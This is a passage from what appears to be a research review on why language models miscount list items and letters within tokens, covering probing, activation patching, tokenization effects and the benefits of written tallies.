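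Garcia's comparison of fine-tuning different parts of the model makes this more plausible. In one run, training only the MLPs gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, although the correct digit's median rank at the last layer was still 3,384th. Training the attention weights that Garcia recommends gave 63.5% in the same comparison, with a median rank of 9th. The most accurate model was therefore not the one with the most readable digit at the last layer, and Garcia accepts that training the MLPs improved accuracy by another route. A more informative experiment would fine-tune on counts of 1 to 5 and test on 6 to 9. If the model already represented the larger counts and only needed a path to the output, learning to report the smaller counts should help it report the larger ones.

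### How much of the argument holds

*RepProbe* (2026), a study of models that count repeated actions in videos, found that a linear probe recovered the count more accurately than the model's answer did. The probe was trained on 1,000 clips with known counts, and its input was the vector from which the output layer computes the answer. Apart from a normalisation step, the output layer is also a linear map of this vector, so the probe is no more powerful than the model's own readout. This makes the result a good reply to the worry that a probe performs computation the model cannot.

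This shows that an output layer of the same kind could give better answers, but not that the model's existing one could, because its rows are fixed and are also used for every other task. "The model could use the count" may mean that a small change to the weights would be enough, or that the present weights already contain a working route that something blocks. The probes and the nine-row repair support only the first, weaker claim.

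*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* reports that, in four models that read images, probes for the true count reached their full accuracy at earlier layers than probes for the model's answer, which peaked near the end of the network. In the later layers, a probe that treated the count as a single quantity became unreliable, while one that treated each count as a separate class still worked. The count information may therefore change form late in the network without disappearing.

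Small changes to the prompt give better evidence that the model has the right count but fails to output it. Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 when told to count ten apples separated by spaces, but 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate them. With these separators, the MLP in layer 26 favours the right number instead of the wrong one. The model also answers 10 with spaces if the prompt asks "how many" instead of telling it to count.

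But a new separator changes the vectors throughout the list, so the model may be computing a better count, not just outputting the one it already had. Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would take the last position's vector just before layer 26 in the prompt with spaces and insert it into the prompt with commas. If the answer stayed at 10, the vector from the failed prompt would have contained a count that the late layers could use, or at least nothing that prevented a right answer.

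For now, the evidence supports a limited version of the delivery view. When models miscount short lists, their vectors usually contain enough information for a linear readout to recover the right number, and in some models late MLPs help produce the wrong one. In lists of one-token items, that information could be just length, but Garcia's passages show that it can be more than length. The interventions with high success rates all rely on examples with known counts to supply the right number. Removing or reversing a late MLP does not supply it, and corrects only a minority of the errors.

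The view explains even less about the collapse on long lists, because beyond the counting capacity Dai and Fan's readouts were rarely exact either.

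## Counting letters inside tokens

Each "apple" in a list has its own token position, where the model can keep a running count, but the letters inside a token don't have separate positions. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model has to retrieve the spelling of each token and then add up the r's.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o divides "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). Other models may divide it differently.

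| Token | r's in the token | r's so far |
|---|---|---|
| st | 0 | 0 |
| raw | 1 | 1 |
| berry | 2 | 3 |

Each apple in a list adds one to the count, but these tokens add 0, 1 and 2. If $c_r(t)$ is the number of r's in token $t$, the answer is

$$c_r(\text{st}) + c_r(\text{raw}) + c_r(\text{berry}) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.$$

The input does not contain the number of times each letter appears in each token, so the model must have learned these counts. For 26 letters and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, like that of Qwen3-8B, there are nearly four million counts, most of them zero. A model that knows "berry" contains an r, but not that it contains two, will answer 2 for the number of r's in "strawberry" even if it adds correctly. When a word is a single token, the model doesn't need to add, but it still has to recall the spelling.

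### How models learn spelling

Ordinary text rarely mentions which letters a word contains, because human readers can see them. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied how models learn spelling from indirect evidence. They trained small transformers from scratch on 19 text-editing tasks, 12 of which involved letters, such as removing every r from a sentence or writing words backwards. None of the tasks involved counting. The vocabularies contained up to 32,768 random strings, each a single token, so the models could learn a token's letters only from the examples.

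Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. The number of training steps before the rise grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{|V|k}$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $k$ the number of letters per token. In a model with 45 million parameters and four-letter tokens, the rise came after 180,000 steps with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and after 260,000 steps with 16,384, a ratio of 1.44 that is close to the predicted $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A model with 150 million parameters learned in less than half the time, while one with 10 million had not learned after 750,000 steps. Adding a small module that let each token attend to its own letters reduced the 45-million-parameter model's time to 53,000 steps for both vocabularies. The model was therefore capable of the tasks but slow to learn how its tokens were spelled.

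Pretrained language models learn a good deal about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, placed words in a sentence containing no question, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and fitted linear probes to the word's own tokens. In all 16 open-weight models tested (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), the probes recovered a word's first, last and most frequent letters better than predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length. About 70% to 80% of this advantage for the last and most frequent letters, and just over half for the first letter, was already present in the token's initial vector, before any layer had processed it.

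Later layers add to this information. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports that models reconstruct letters in their middle and upper layers when they spell a token. *StochasTok* reports that models learn more about spelling when pretraining varies how the same text is split into tokens, presumably because a word like "berry" then sometimes appears in smaller pieces.

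### Letter counts in small open-weight models

Knowing which letters a token contains is not enough to count them. Datta and colleagues tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, six base models and six tuned to follow instructions. For the base models, a typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's most probable next token was its answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across the 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score 33%.

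The base models scored close to that, for different reasons. The Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers. The instruction-tuned models mostly alternated between 1 and 2 and scored around 40%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

To find out whether the models had the right count internally, Datta and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier for each letter. They tested each classifier on words, or on individual tokens, that were not in its training data. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B.

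| Vector that the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An individual token | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| The last token of the word | The letter's count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| The last token of the prompt | The letter's count in the whole word | Below 80% |

If the probes measure a count, the second row suggests that the model has combined the letters from a word's tokens by the end of the word. The third row suggests that some of this information does not reach the answer position. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

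We can be less certain that the probes read a count. Datta and colleagues left out the usual control tasks because testing on new words prevents a probe from memorising the answers, but a probe could still use shortcuts. Longer words contain more e's on average, so a probe that detects only word length will do better than guessing. When Acharya and colleagues compared probes for counts with predictors based on such shortcuts, the probes did no better. The team could measure a separate signal only after choosing words for which length, repeated letters and the identity of the queried letter did not help predict the count. For the number of different letters in a word, the signal at the word's tokens was then 8 to 10 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. Shortcuts may not explain scores as high as 80% or 90%, but without a comparison with shortcut-based predictors,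 it is unclear how much of those scores comes from counting.

The loss of information between the word and the answer position may also be smaller in larger models. Acharya and colleagues used probes to recover a word's last letter at both positions, again comparing them with simple predictors. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe beat the simple predictors by 31 points at the word and 26 at the answer position. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it beat them by 34 points at the word and 43 at the answer position. Across the 16 models, the information at the answer position grew with model size, but only in the later layers.

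By contrast, probes on a word's own tokens recovered its length no better than the simple predictors did, but probes at the answer position recovered it well when the prompt included a question about it. Models thus seem to assemble some properties of a word only when a task requires them. The result for last letters may not apply to letter counts, which require adding as well as recall.

### Tracing the letters to the answer

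Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. A clean prompt might ask for the a's in "apple", with one a, and a corrupted prompt for the a's in "ada", with two. They patched one component's clean output into the corrupted run and measured how far the preference for the clean answer returned. The preference $\Delta$ is the right number's logit minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. If this preference is $\Delta_0$ in the corrupted run, $\Delta_1$ in the clean run and $\Delta'$ after the patch, the recovered share is

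$$\frac{\Delta' - \Delta_0}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}.$$

A share of 1 means that the patch restored the whole preference, and a negative share means that it made the preference weaker.

Information moved from the word and the queried letter to later positions from the middle layers onward, but no single attention layer was responsible for much of it. Many layers showed recoveries of less than 5% each. No individual head had an attention pattern suggesting that it specialised in carrying letter information to the answer. Datta and colleagues suggest that the information is scattered over many heads and that the model combines it poorly at the end.

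Another possibility is that these models have no working route for the count. Datta and colleagues used only pairs in which $\Delta_1$ was positive, but a positive value does not mean that the model answered correctly. If the logits for 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 4 and 1 and the right answer is 2, then

$$\Delta = 4 - \frac{5+1}{2} = 1,$$

although the model answers 1. For a model that gives nearly the same answer to every prompt, patching may trace small shifts in preference and not a method of counting.

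### The last layers and the wrong answer

To see where the wrong answer emerges, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model had answered incorrectly. They tracked the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. The table shows how much each late component widened this gap on average, in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
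|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

They call such components negative circuits and conclude that the last layers suppress a correct count. Patching gave some support for this. In Qwen2.5-3B, inserting one late attention head's output from the clean prompt weakened the preference for the right answer by 10% to 15%.

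The growing gap is weak evidence of suppression. The model answered every prompt incorrectly, so the gap had to be positive by the end. In early layers, the logit lens usually gives number tokens very little probability, so the gap starts near zero and must grow in whichever layers turn the model's vector into an answer. It would grow late even if the right number had never scored highest and the last layers were only producing the model's usual "1". To show suppression, the right number's own score would have to fall, or removing the late MLP would have to improve the answer. Datta and colleagues did not remove any MLPs.

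Late errors in counting items resemble those in counting letters in some respects. In both tasks, probes can recover the right number from models that answer wrongly, the wrong answer takes over near the end of the network, and the models favour particular numbers. But the evidence that later layers displace a correct answer is stronger for items. Ait Hou and colleagues found that the right digit ranked first midway through three models, and they corrected some errors by changing late MLPs. Late layers turn internal information into output tokens in any task, so errors in two tasks can appear at the same depth for different reasons. Changing the same MLP in one model and testing both letters and list items would show whether the errors share a cause.

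### How much tokenization explains

Researchers disagree about whether tokenization causes letter-counting errors, partly because they test different things. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) made strings of random a's and b's and wrote each in four formats that alter how it splits into tokens. A plain string such as "abbab" typically forms tokens of two to four letters. Spaces or commas separate the letters but often merge with them into one token, while quotation marks and commas together give each letter a token of its own. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. These are its scores for counting the a's, answering directly or with a written tally:

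| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, tally | 30–40 letters, tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 6.4% | 45.7% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 7.5% | 58.4% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 10.2% | 55.4% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 7.9% | 96.8% | 56.1% |

When the model answered directly, separating the letters helped on short strings, but on long ones it was almost always wrong in every format. Once each letter has its own token, the model no longer has to recall spelling, but it still has to count a list of mixed items. Separate tokens helped a lot only when the model wrote a tally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model tested only with a tally, also did better with separated letters. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, its score for counting a's rose from 50.6% for plain strings to 91.4% with commas.

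Random strings probably exaggerate the effect of tokenization on real words, because a model has much less opportunity to learn the spelling of a token like "abaa" than of "berry". *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested words by giving models the word in question one letter per token, which did not improve their performance and sometimes worsened it. This suggests that merging letters into tokens is not the only obstacle. However, models rarely see words split this way during training, so the unusual input may have cancelled out any benefit.

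Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 unaltered English words and asked for the count of every letter in each. GPT-4o got at least one letter wrong in 17% of the words, and most of the other models did so in more than half. Word frequency made almost no difference. The number of repeated letters mattered most. Its rank correlation with error ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens.

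The models rarely listed letters that were absent, and they were usually right about letters that occurred once. When a letter occurred twice or more, they made many more errors and mostly undercounted. The error rate for double letters was similar whether both copies were in one token or in two. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is counting, not tokenization.

They also mention a simpler possibility that fits their results, which is that the model answers 1 for any letter it recognises. It would then be right about single letters and wrong about repeated ones, wherever the token boundaries fall. Such a model might have poor information about how often a letter occurs within a token, or might have accurate information but fail to add the counts. Comparing one token with two cannot distinguish these explanations.

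Scores also depend heavily on the choice of words when a model tends to answer 1. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on counting a given letter in strings of 4 to 10 characters. Accuracy averaged 77.3%, ranging from 61.9% for Llama-3.3-70B to 89.5% for GPT-4o. Uzan and Pinter balanced the strings by length but not by correct answer, and most letters in short words occur only once. A model that always answers 1 could therefore score well on *CHARBENCH* but only 33% on Datta and colleagues' prompts.

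In the same benchmark, correct answers had an average correlation of −0.31 with the letter's true count, −0.21 with the word's length, and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. Tokenization could still be a cause. A word's letters are hidden whether it forms one long token or three shorter ones, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much spelling the model has to recall. Tokenization had a clearer effect when models had to give a letter's position in the word. Accuracy at finding a letter's first occurrence averaged only 43.6%, and it was lower when the letter was inside a longer token.

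Newer models perform well on a related task, counting all the characters in a string. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave the Qwen3.5 models four examples and had them answer without reasoning. Accuracy was 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Hou, Hu and Zhang report in *SubTokenTest* that recent models are still weak at counting one particular letter, which they attribute to tokenization.

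Larni and colleagues also attribute errors in character counts to tokenization. Without examples or reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Random strings scored higher than English words with the same number of tokens. Neither comparison controls for length. Words with more tokens are usually longer, and random strings were shorter than English words with the same number of tokens. English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9, so a four-token word would have about 13 characters and a four-token random string about 8.

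A fairer comparison matched each English word with a random string of the same length, which usually splits into smaller tokens. Across several character tasks, results for words and random strings differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. This supports the idea that tokenization affects performance, but most comparisons showed no clear difference.

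Tokenization explains why a model has to recall spelling, and the results for random strings show that tokenization can matter a lot when the spelling is unfamiliar. It does not explain why models fail on long strings even when each letter has its own token.

### Adding up token lengths

Models can keep an approximate count of characters when the text they predict depends on it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters it has read since the last line break and judge whether the next word will fit, but it never has to state the count.

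The initial vector of each token contains information about its length. In the first two layers, several attention heads use the previous line break as a starting point and combine the lengths of the tokens after it. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and corrects it for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Leaving aside the differences between heads, the sum for $n$ tokens of lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ is roughly

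$$4n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - 4).$$

If "Four score and seven" splits into four tokens of 4, 6, 4 and 6 characters, counting the spaces, this gives $16 + (0+2+0+2) = 20$. The real calculation is less exact, and probes after the first layers were typically off by about five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along the curve. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a very large range of values. A separate dimension for each count would take up too much of the vector. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in a small space, though larger counts are still less precise.

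The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the vectors with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of whether the line would end. Removing that part mainly harmed predictions where a line break came next. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with open-weight models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

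Predicting line breaks and counting r's both require the model to add up learned amounts from different tokens. But a token's length is fixed, while its contribution to a letter count depends on which letter the question names. Text with fixed line widths also gives a model practice at the end of every line, while ordinary text seldom mentions letter counts. A line-break prediction can still be right when the character count is off by a few, if the next word clearly fits or clearly does not, but miscounting by one r always makes the answer wrong.

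## Counting by writing out a tally

When a model answers directly, it has to produce the total in one pass through its layers. If it writes a tally first, each token gets its own pass and becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model is counting city records in an essay and has written "1. Seoul, 2. Beijing". It now has to find the next record, write 3 and copy the city's name. The steps are the same for every later record, and the last number in the tally is the total.

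Writing a number can also remove noise. An internal count may lie somewhere between the typical vectors for 7 and 8, but the model must output a single number token, so later positions receive either a 7 or an 8. This removes a small error if the token is correct, but a wrong token becomes part of the text that later steps build on.

Written reasoning helped every group of models that Shan and colleagues tested on scattered records. It raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over passages of up to 20,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B improved from 45.3% to 96.5% and Gemma-4-E4B from 29.2% to 79.4%. The gain could be much smaller in long passages. Gemma-4-E4B improved only from 33% to 43% with 5 records in 20,000 tokens.

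Reasoning before answering can reduce accuracy. When a 100,000-token passage contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered directly and 14 times out of 30 when it reasoned first. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it used up its 4,096 output tokens, usually by repeating phrases.

### Attention to one record at a time

In direct answers, some attention heads spread their attention over many records at once. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B wrote a tally, Shan and colleagues found heads that mostly attended to the next record to be listed. They scored each head $h$ by the share of its attention that goes to that record:

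$$T_h = \sum_{s \in S_k} A_h(q_k, s)$$

Here $q_k$ is the position just before the $k$-th item of the tally, $S_k$ is the set of tokens in the $k$-th record, and $A_h$ is the attention weight. Just before the model wrote the third, fourth and fifth items of its tally, the next record received 92%, 89% and 90% of one Qwen head's attention on records.

To test whether the models need these heads, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring ones, 128 in Qwen and 6 in Gemma, just before the last item of ten tallies. Qwen then failed to write the right record 60 percentage points more often, and Gemma 80 points more often. Switching off random heads from the same layers raised the failure rate by 10 points in Qwen and 6.7 in Gemma.

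The total was wrong in every case, but that result is harder to interpret because the heads stayed off until the end of the answer, which could also have affected how the model read its finished list. Switching off random heads also raised the rate of wrong totals, by 37 and 57 percentage points.

Qwen still found the next record at least nine times out of ten with 64 attention heads switched off, but Gemma found it only one time in ten with a single head in layer 30 switched off. Some of Qwen's remaining heads attended more strongly to the next record when others were off, so they may have acted as backups.

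### How distinct the running counts become

When the model attends to a single record at each tally item, the vector at that item could represent the running count more clearly. Shan and colleagues examined this in 30 passages with ten records each, assigning each vector the running count whose average vector was nearest. This gave the right count 98% of the time at the items of Qwen's tally, compared with 46% at the records in the passage when the model answered directly.

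The 98% comes from favourable cases, because the researchers had selected correct, complete tallies with consecutive numbers in a fixed format. When an item begins with "7.", a method that recovers a 7 from the item's vector may just be detecting the written number. Without this selection, on passages with one to ten records, accuracy at the tally items was 59% in Qwen and 72% in Gemma. At the records in the passage, it was 46% and 40%, so accuracy was still higher at the tally items, though only modestly in Qwen.

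The difference was larger at the answer position in Qwen, where the same kind of matching recovered the true total 99% of the time after a tally and 67% without one. In Gemma the figures were 70% and 58%. Gemma's answers after a tally were also right 70% of the time, so the matching probably failed where the tally was wrong.

### Making a tally skip a record

If the model uses a running count to choose the next item in a tally, changing that count should change which item it writes. Shan and colleagues tested this on tallies without numbers, since the model could use written numbers to keep track of its place. They replaced the vectors for one item with those for the next, such as the fifth city's with the sixth's, and let the model continue. The model would then write the sixth city if the change had no effect, or skip to the seventh if it followed the copied vectors.

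With the copied vectors, Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers put an item's own vectors back instead, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so in 2 trials. After a successful skip, the next city was the right successor in all 24 of Qwen's cases and 20 of Gemma's 21, with no further intervention.

In 29 trials with Qwen and 22 with Gemma, copying vectors in the other direction made the model repeat the record it had just listed. Gemma then carried on correctly in 18 of the 22 trials, but Qwen did so in only 5 of 29. The repetition may have acted as a cue for Qwen to check its list or start again.

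Shan and colleagues conclude that the models maintain and update an internal counter, but the results can also be explained without one. The copied vectors include the name of the city, so a model could find the next record by looking for what follows Seoul in the passage. Copying only the last token or last four tokens of an item worked less well than copying all of it, as one would expect if the name matters.

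Two further tests could show whether the model tracks a number or its place in the passage. The first would take the sixth item's vectors from a tally of a different passage, one that shares no cities with the target passage, and insert them into the target tally. A model that then continued with the seventh record would have to be using the number. The second would check the total when a ten-record tally omits one city. A model that counts the lines it wrote should answer 9, and one that uses the copied running count should answer 10.

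### The total comes from the written list

Once the models have written out the tally, their answers depend much more on it than on the passage. Shan and colleagues kept each model's reasoning text and zeroed the vectors at the passage's records in every layer. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. When they zeroed the vectors of the reasoning text, accuracy fell to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma.

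Many of these tallies were numbered, so the model could have copied the last number. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the built-in reasoning mode off and an instruction to list the records as bullet points without numbers:

| Vectors erased | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
| Records in the passage | 91% | 62% |
| The bullet list | 12% | 30% |

The models still relied mainly on what they had written, but the passage now had some influence. With no number to copy, they had to count the bullet points, which they did well. A list of at most ten adjacent bullet points resembles the short lists that models can already count in a single pass. Writing may therefore help partly because it collects scattered items in one place, in a regular format. Copying out a row of identical letters would not help in this way, because the letters are already arranged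 like that.

Small networks trained from scratch also count more accurately when they list the matching items first. Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers to count how often any of three given characters occurred in 256 shuffled characters of Shakespeare. The right answer was between 1 and 10. One network gave the number directly, and the other first copied out the matching characters in order, without numbering them. After the same number of training steps, the network that listed the characters was right 95% of the time, while the one that answered directly was right 21% of the time.

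The network with the list learned to use a list before it learned to write one. At step 400 of 10,000, a classifier could recover the total perfectly from the network's vectors if the researchers supplied a correct list. But the network itself wrote a fully correct list only 2% of the time and answered correctly 12% of the time, so finding the characters was evidently the hard part.

Distinct running counts do not seem to explain the tally's accuracy in this network. At the items of its list, the nearest-average method identified the running count only 15% to 34% of the time, depending on the layer. The comparison uses only one training run per network, and the network with the list also had more text to learn from in each example.

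### Errors accumulate over the steps

A tally replaces one hard step with many easy ones, but every step is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose the model misses or repeats a record with probability $\gamma$ at each step, independently of the other steps. All $N$ steps then succeed with probability

$$p(N) = (1-\gamma)^N \approx 1 - N\gamma,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $N\gamma$ is small. With $\gamma = 0.02$, the model gets 5 records right with probability $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$ and 20 records with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. The table compares this with a much lower error rate and with the noise formula for direct answers, set to give the same 90% at 5 records.

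| Records | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally, $\gamma = 0.02$ | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| Tally, $\gamma = 0.001$ | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Direct answer, noise formula | 90% | 59% | 32% | 13% |

A small improvement in each step therefore makes a large difference to long tallies. The formula also explains why longer passages reduce accuracy more when they contain many records, since any rise in $\gamma$ applies at every step.

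Shan and colleagues fitted this formula to the median accuracy of their models, with a separate $\gamma$ for each passage length and an allowance for failures unrelated to the count. It explained 92% of the variation at counts left out of the fitting, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The noise formula for direct answers was typically off by 15.2 points.

A good fit does not prove that the steps fail independently. The researchers estimated $\gamma$ from final answers, not by checking each line, and the formula ignores errors that cancel, such as missing one record and listing another twice. The formula also extrapolates badly. The researchers assumed that $\gamma$ rises linearly with passage length, fitted the formula to passages of up to 20,000 tokens and applied it to passages of 25,000 to 100,000. The predictions were typically off by 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B.

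### Dividing a list into parts

A model can tally without listing every item by counting short stretches internally, writing down each partial count and adding them up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this on lists that repeat one fruit or animal. They gave each model either a plain comma-separated list or the same list divided into parts by vertical bars, and asked it either to answer directly or to write intermediate steps. Parts had 6 to 9 items for open-weight models and 15 to 25 for commercial ones. The table shows accuracy on the shortest and longest lists in each test.

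| Model | Items | Plain list, direct | Plain list, steps | Parts, direct | Parts, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11–20 | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11–20 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 51–60 | 70% | 58% | 37% | 96% |
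| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51–60 | 52% | 95% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model needs both a list divided into parts and written steps. This holds for four of the five models. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained a great deal from written steps alone and, on the longest lists, even more from the divided list alone. It is a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the parts in hidden text before giving its "direct" answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, is a smaller exception. On lists of 41 to 50 items, it scored 75% when it answered directly from a divided list and 52% when it wrote the partial counts.

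The plain-list condition is also a weak test of written tallies. The prompt included "Let's count step by step" but did not ask for a number next to each item, so a model could write a few sentences and then give a count without tallying. The prompt for divided lists specified a line for each part.

Dividing the list often made direct answers worse. The running count restarts at each bar, so the highest count is the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama 3's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen2.5's equaled that size, which fits the maximum rule from the group's earlier work.

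### From the end of a part to the total

Hasani and colleagues used CountScope to trace the partial counts through Qwen2.5-7B. They found that the last comma in each part reliably encoded that part's count. The last item also encoded it clearly in the first part, but in later parts the vertical bar contained more of the count information.

Just before the model wrote a partial count, such as the 4 in "part 2: 4", its attention peaked at the last item and last comma of the second part, mainly in layers 19 to 23 of 28. Zeroing the vectors at these two positions sharply lowered the probability of the correct partial count. When the researchers blocked individual attention heads, head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for this step.

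The model then computed the total from the partial counts it had written. Just before the final answer, it attended strongly to these counts and only weakly to the original items. Head 1 in layer 22 had the greatest effect at this stage. Blocking any one head had a limited effect, probably because several heads carry the same information.

Swapping partial counts between two answers confirmed the last step. For example, one answer might contain the partial counts 7, 4 and 8, which add up to 19, and another 5, 6 and 3, which add up to 14. The researchers exchanged the vectors for the middle number, and for the colon and space before it, in layers 18 to 24. The written text stayed the same, but the models' totals changed to match the exchanged numbers, here $7+6+8=21$ and $5+4+3=12$.

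Most of the remaining errors came from the partial counts, not the addition. Qwen2.5 got the partial counts right 53% of the time and the final addition right 86% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 89% and 100%.

Qwen2.5's errors imply a higher failure rate per part on longer lists. Lists of 11 to 20 items had about two parts, and 95% accuracy implies that the model got each part right about 97% of the time. Lists of 41 to 50 items had about six parts, and 24% accuracy implies only about 79% per part, although the parts were no larger. The model may have had trouble finding the right part among several that looked alike. When Hasani and colleagues put a label such as "part1:" in front of each part, accuracy on lists of 31 to 40 items rose from 38% to 64%.

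### No median gain on identical items

Dai and Fan compared how well 77 models counted undivided rows of identical letters with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned.

Individual models changed considerably in both directions. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 rose from 113 items to 152 and GLM-4.7-Flash from 15 to 30, while GPT-5.6 Terra Pro fell from 174 to 120. The output limit does not explain the small median difference. When Dai and Fan quadrupled the limit for the sixteen reasoning models that had exhausted it, the median difference between reasoning on and off rose from zero to one item, though ten of the sixteen still reached the new limit.

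They attribute the result to a lack of landmarks. A model that has written "17. Seoul" can find Seoul in the passage and move on to the next record. But after writing "17. a" for a row of identical letters, it would have to count again to find its place.

To support this, they gave three models long tasks whose steps are easy to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count 89 identical letters, followed about 300 links in a chain of words, each of which pointed to the next. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting capacity of 115, tracked a simple four-state machine through 320 changes with 97% accuracy. The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash fit less well, because it lost track of a running total after 276 additions and subtractions, below its counting capacity of 352.

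Tracking objects that swap places allows a closer comparison of models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the number of swaps that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6, but raised their counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. When Dai and Fan transplanted internal vectors from a different history into gemma-4-26b and let it reason, the model reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

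### Whether missing landmarks are the cause

Some of Dai and Fan's evidence is difficult to reconcile with their explanation. They asked two models to copy a row of identical letters exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 letters, five times its counting capacity of 89, and Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420. Dai and Fan argue that copying gives the model an anchor at every token, but the letters in the row are just as alike when a model copies them as when it counts them. Claude Sonnet 5 must have some way to keep its place, or at least to match the length of its copy to the original, that works far beyond its counting capacity.

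A simpler possibility is that the models seldom carried out a proper tally. Dai and Fan examined the reasoning text behind 697 wrong answers, and in 434 of them the answer did not follow from the visible text. In some traces the model described counting without doing it, and in others it chose a number before it started counting. Correct answers could also fail to follow from the text. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and then gave the correct answer, 198. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have contained more counting than the visible text.

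The most direct test of the explanation would be to have models copy the row with a number next to each letter, as in "1 a, 2 a, 3 a". If Claude Sonnet 5 did this correctly up to 400 letters, missing landmarks could not explain why it normally fails at 89. If it kept numbering past the end of the row or stopped early, the explanation would gain support, because the numbers are easy to continue.

Researchers could also add landmarks without changing the count, for instance by giving every letter a different tag. If the explanation is right, reasoning should then raise the capacity well above that of direct answers to the same tagged list.

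The divided lists come close to this second test, and the results mostly favour Dai and Fan. The items were identical, and written steps rarely helped on plain lists but helped a great deal when bars separated the parts. Labelling the parts helped further. However, the bars also made each part short enough to count internally, so the gain does not come from landmarks alone.

Other results suggest that landmarks are not strictly necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro tripled its accuracy on plain lists of 91 to 100 identical items when it wrote out its steps. A written tally also helped GPT-4o mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's when each letter had its own token, although patterns such as "abba" may have helped it keep its place.

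### Whether models count unprompted

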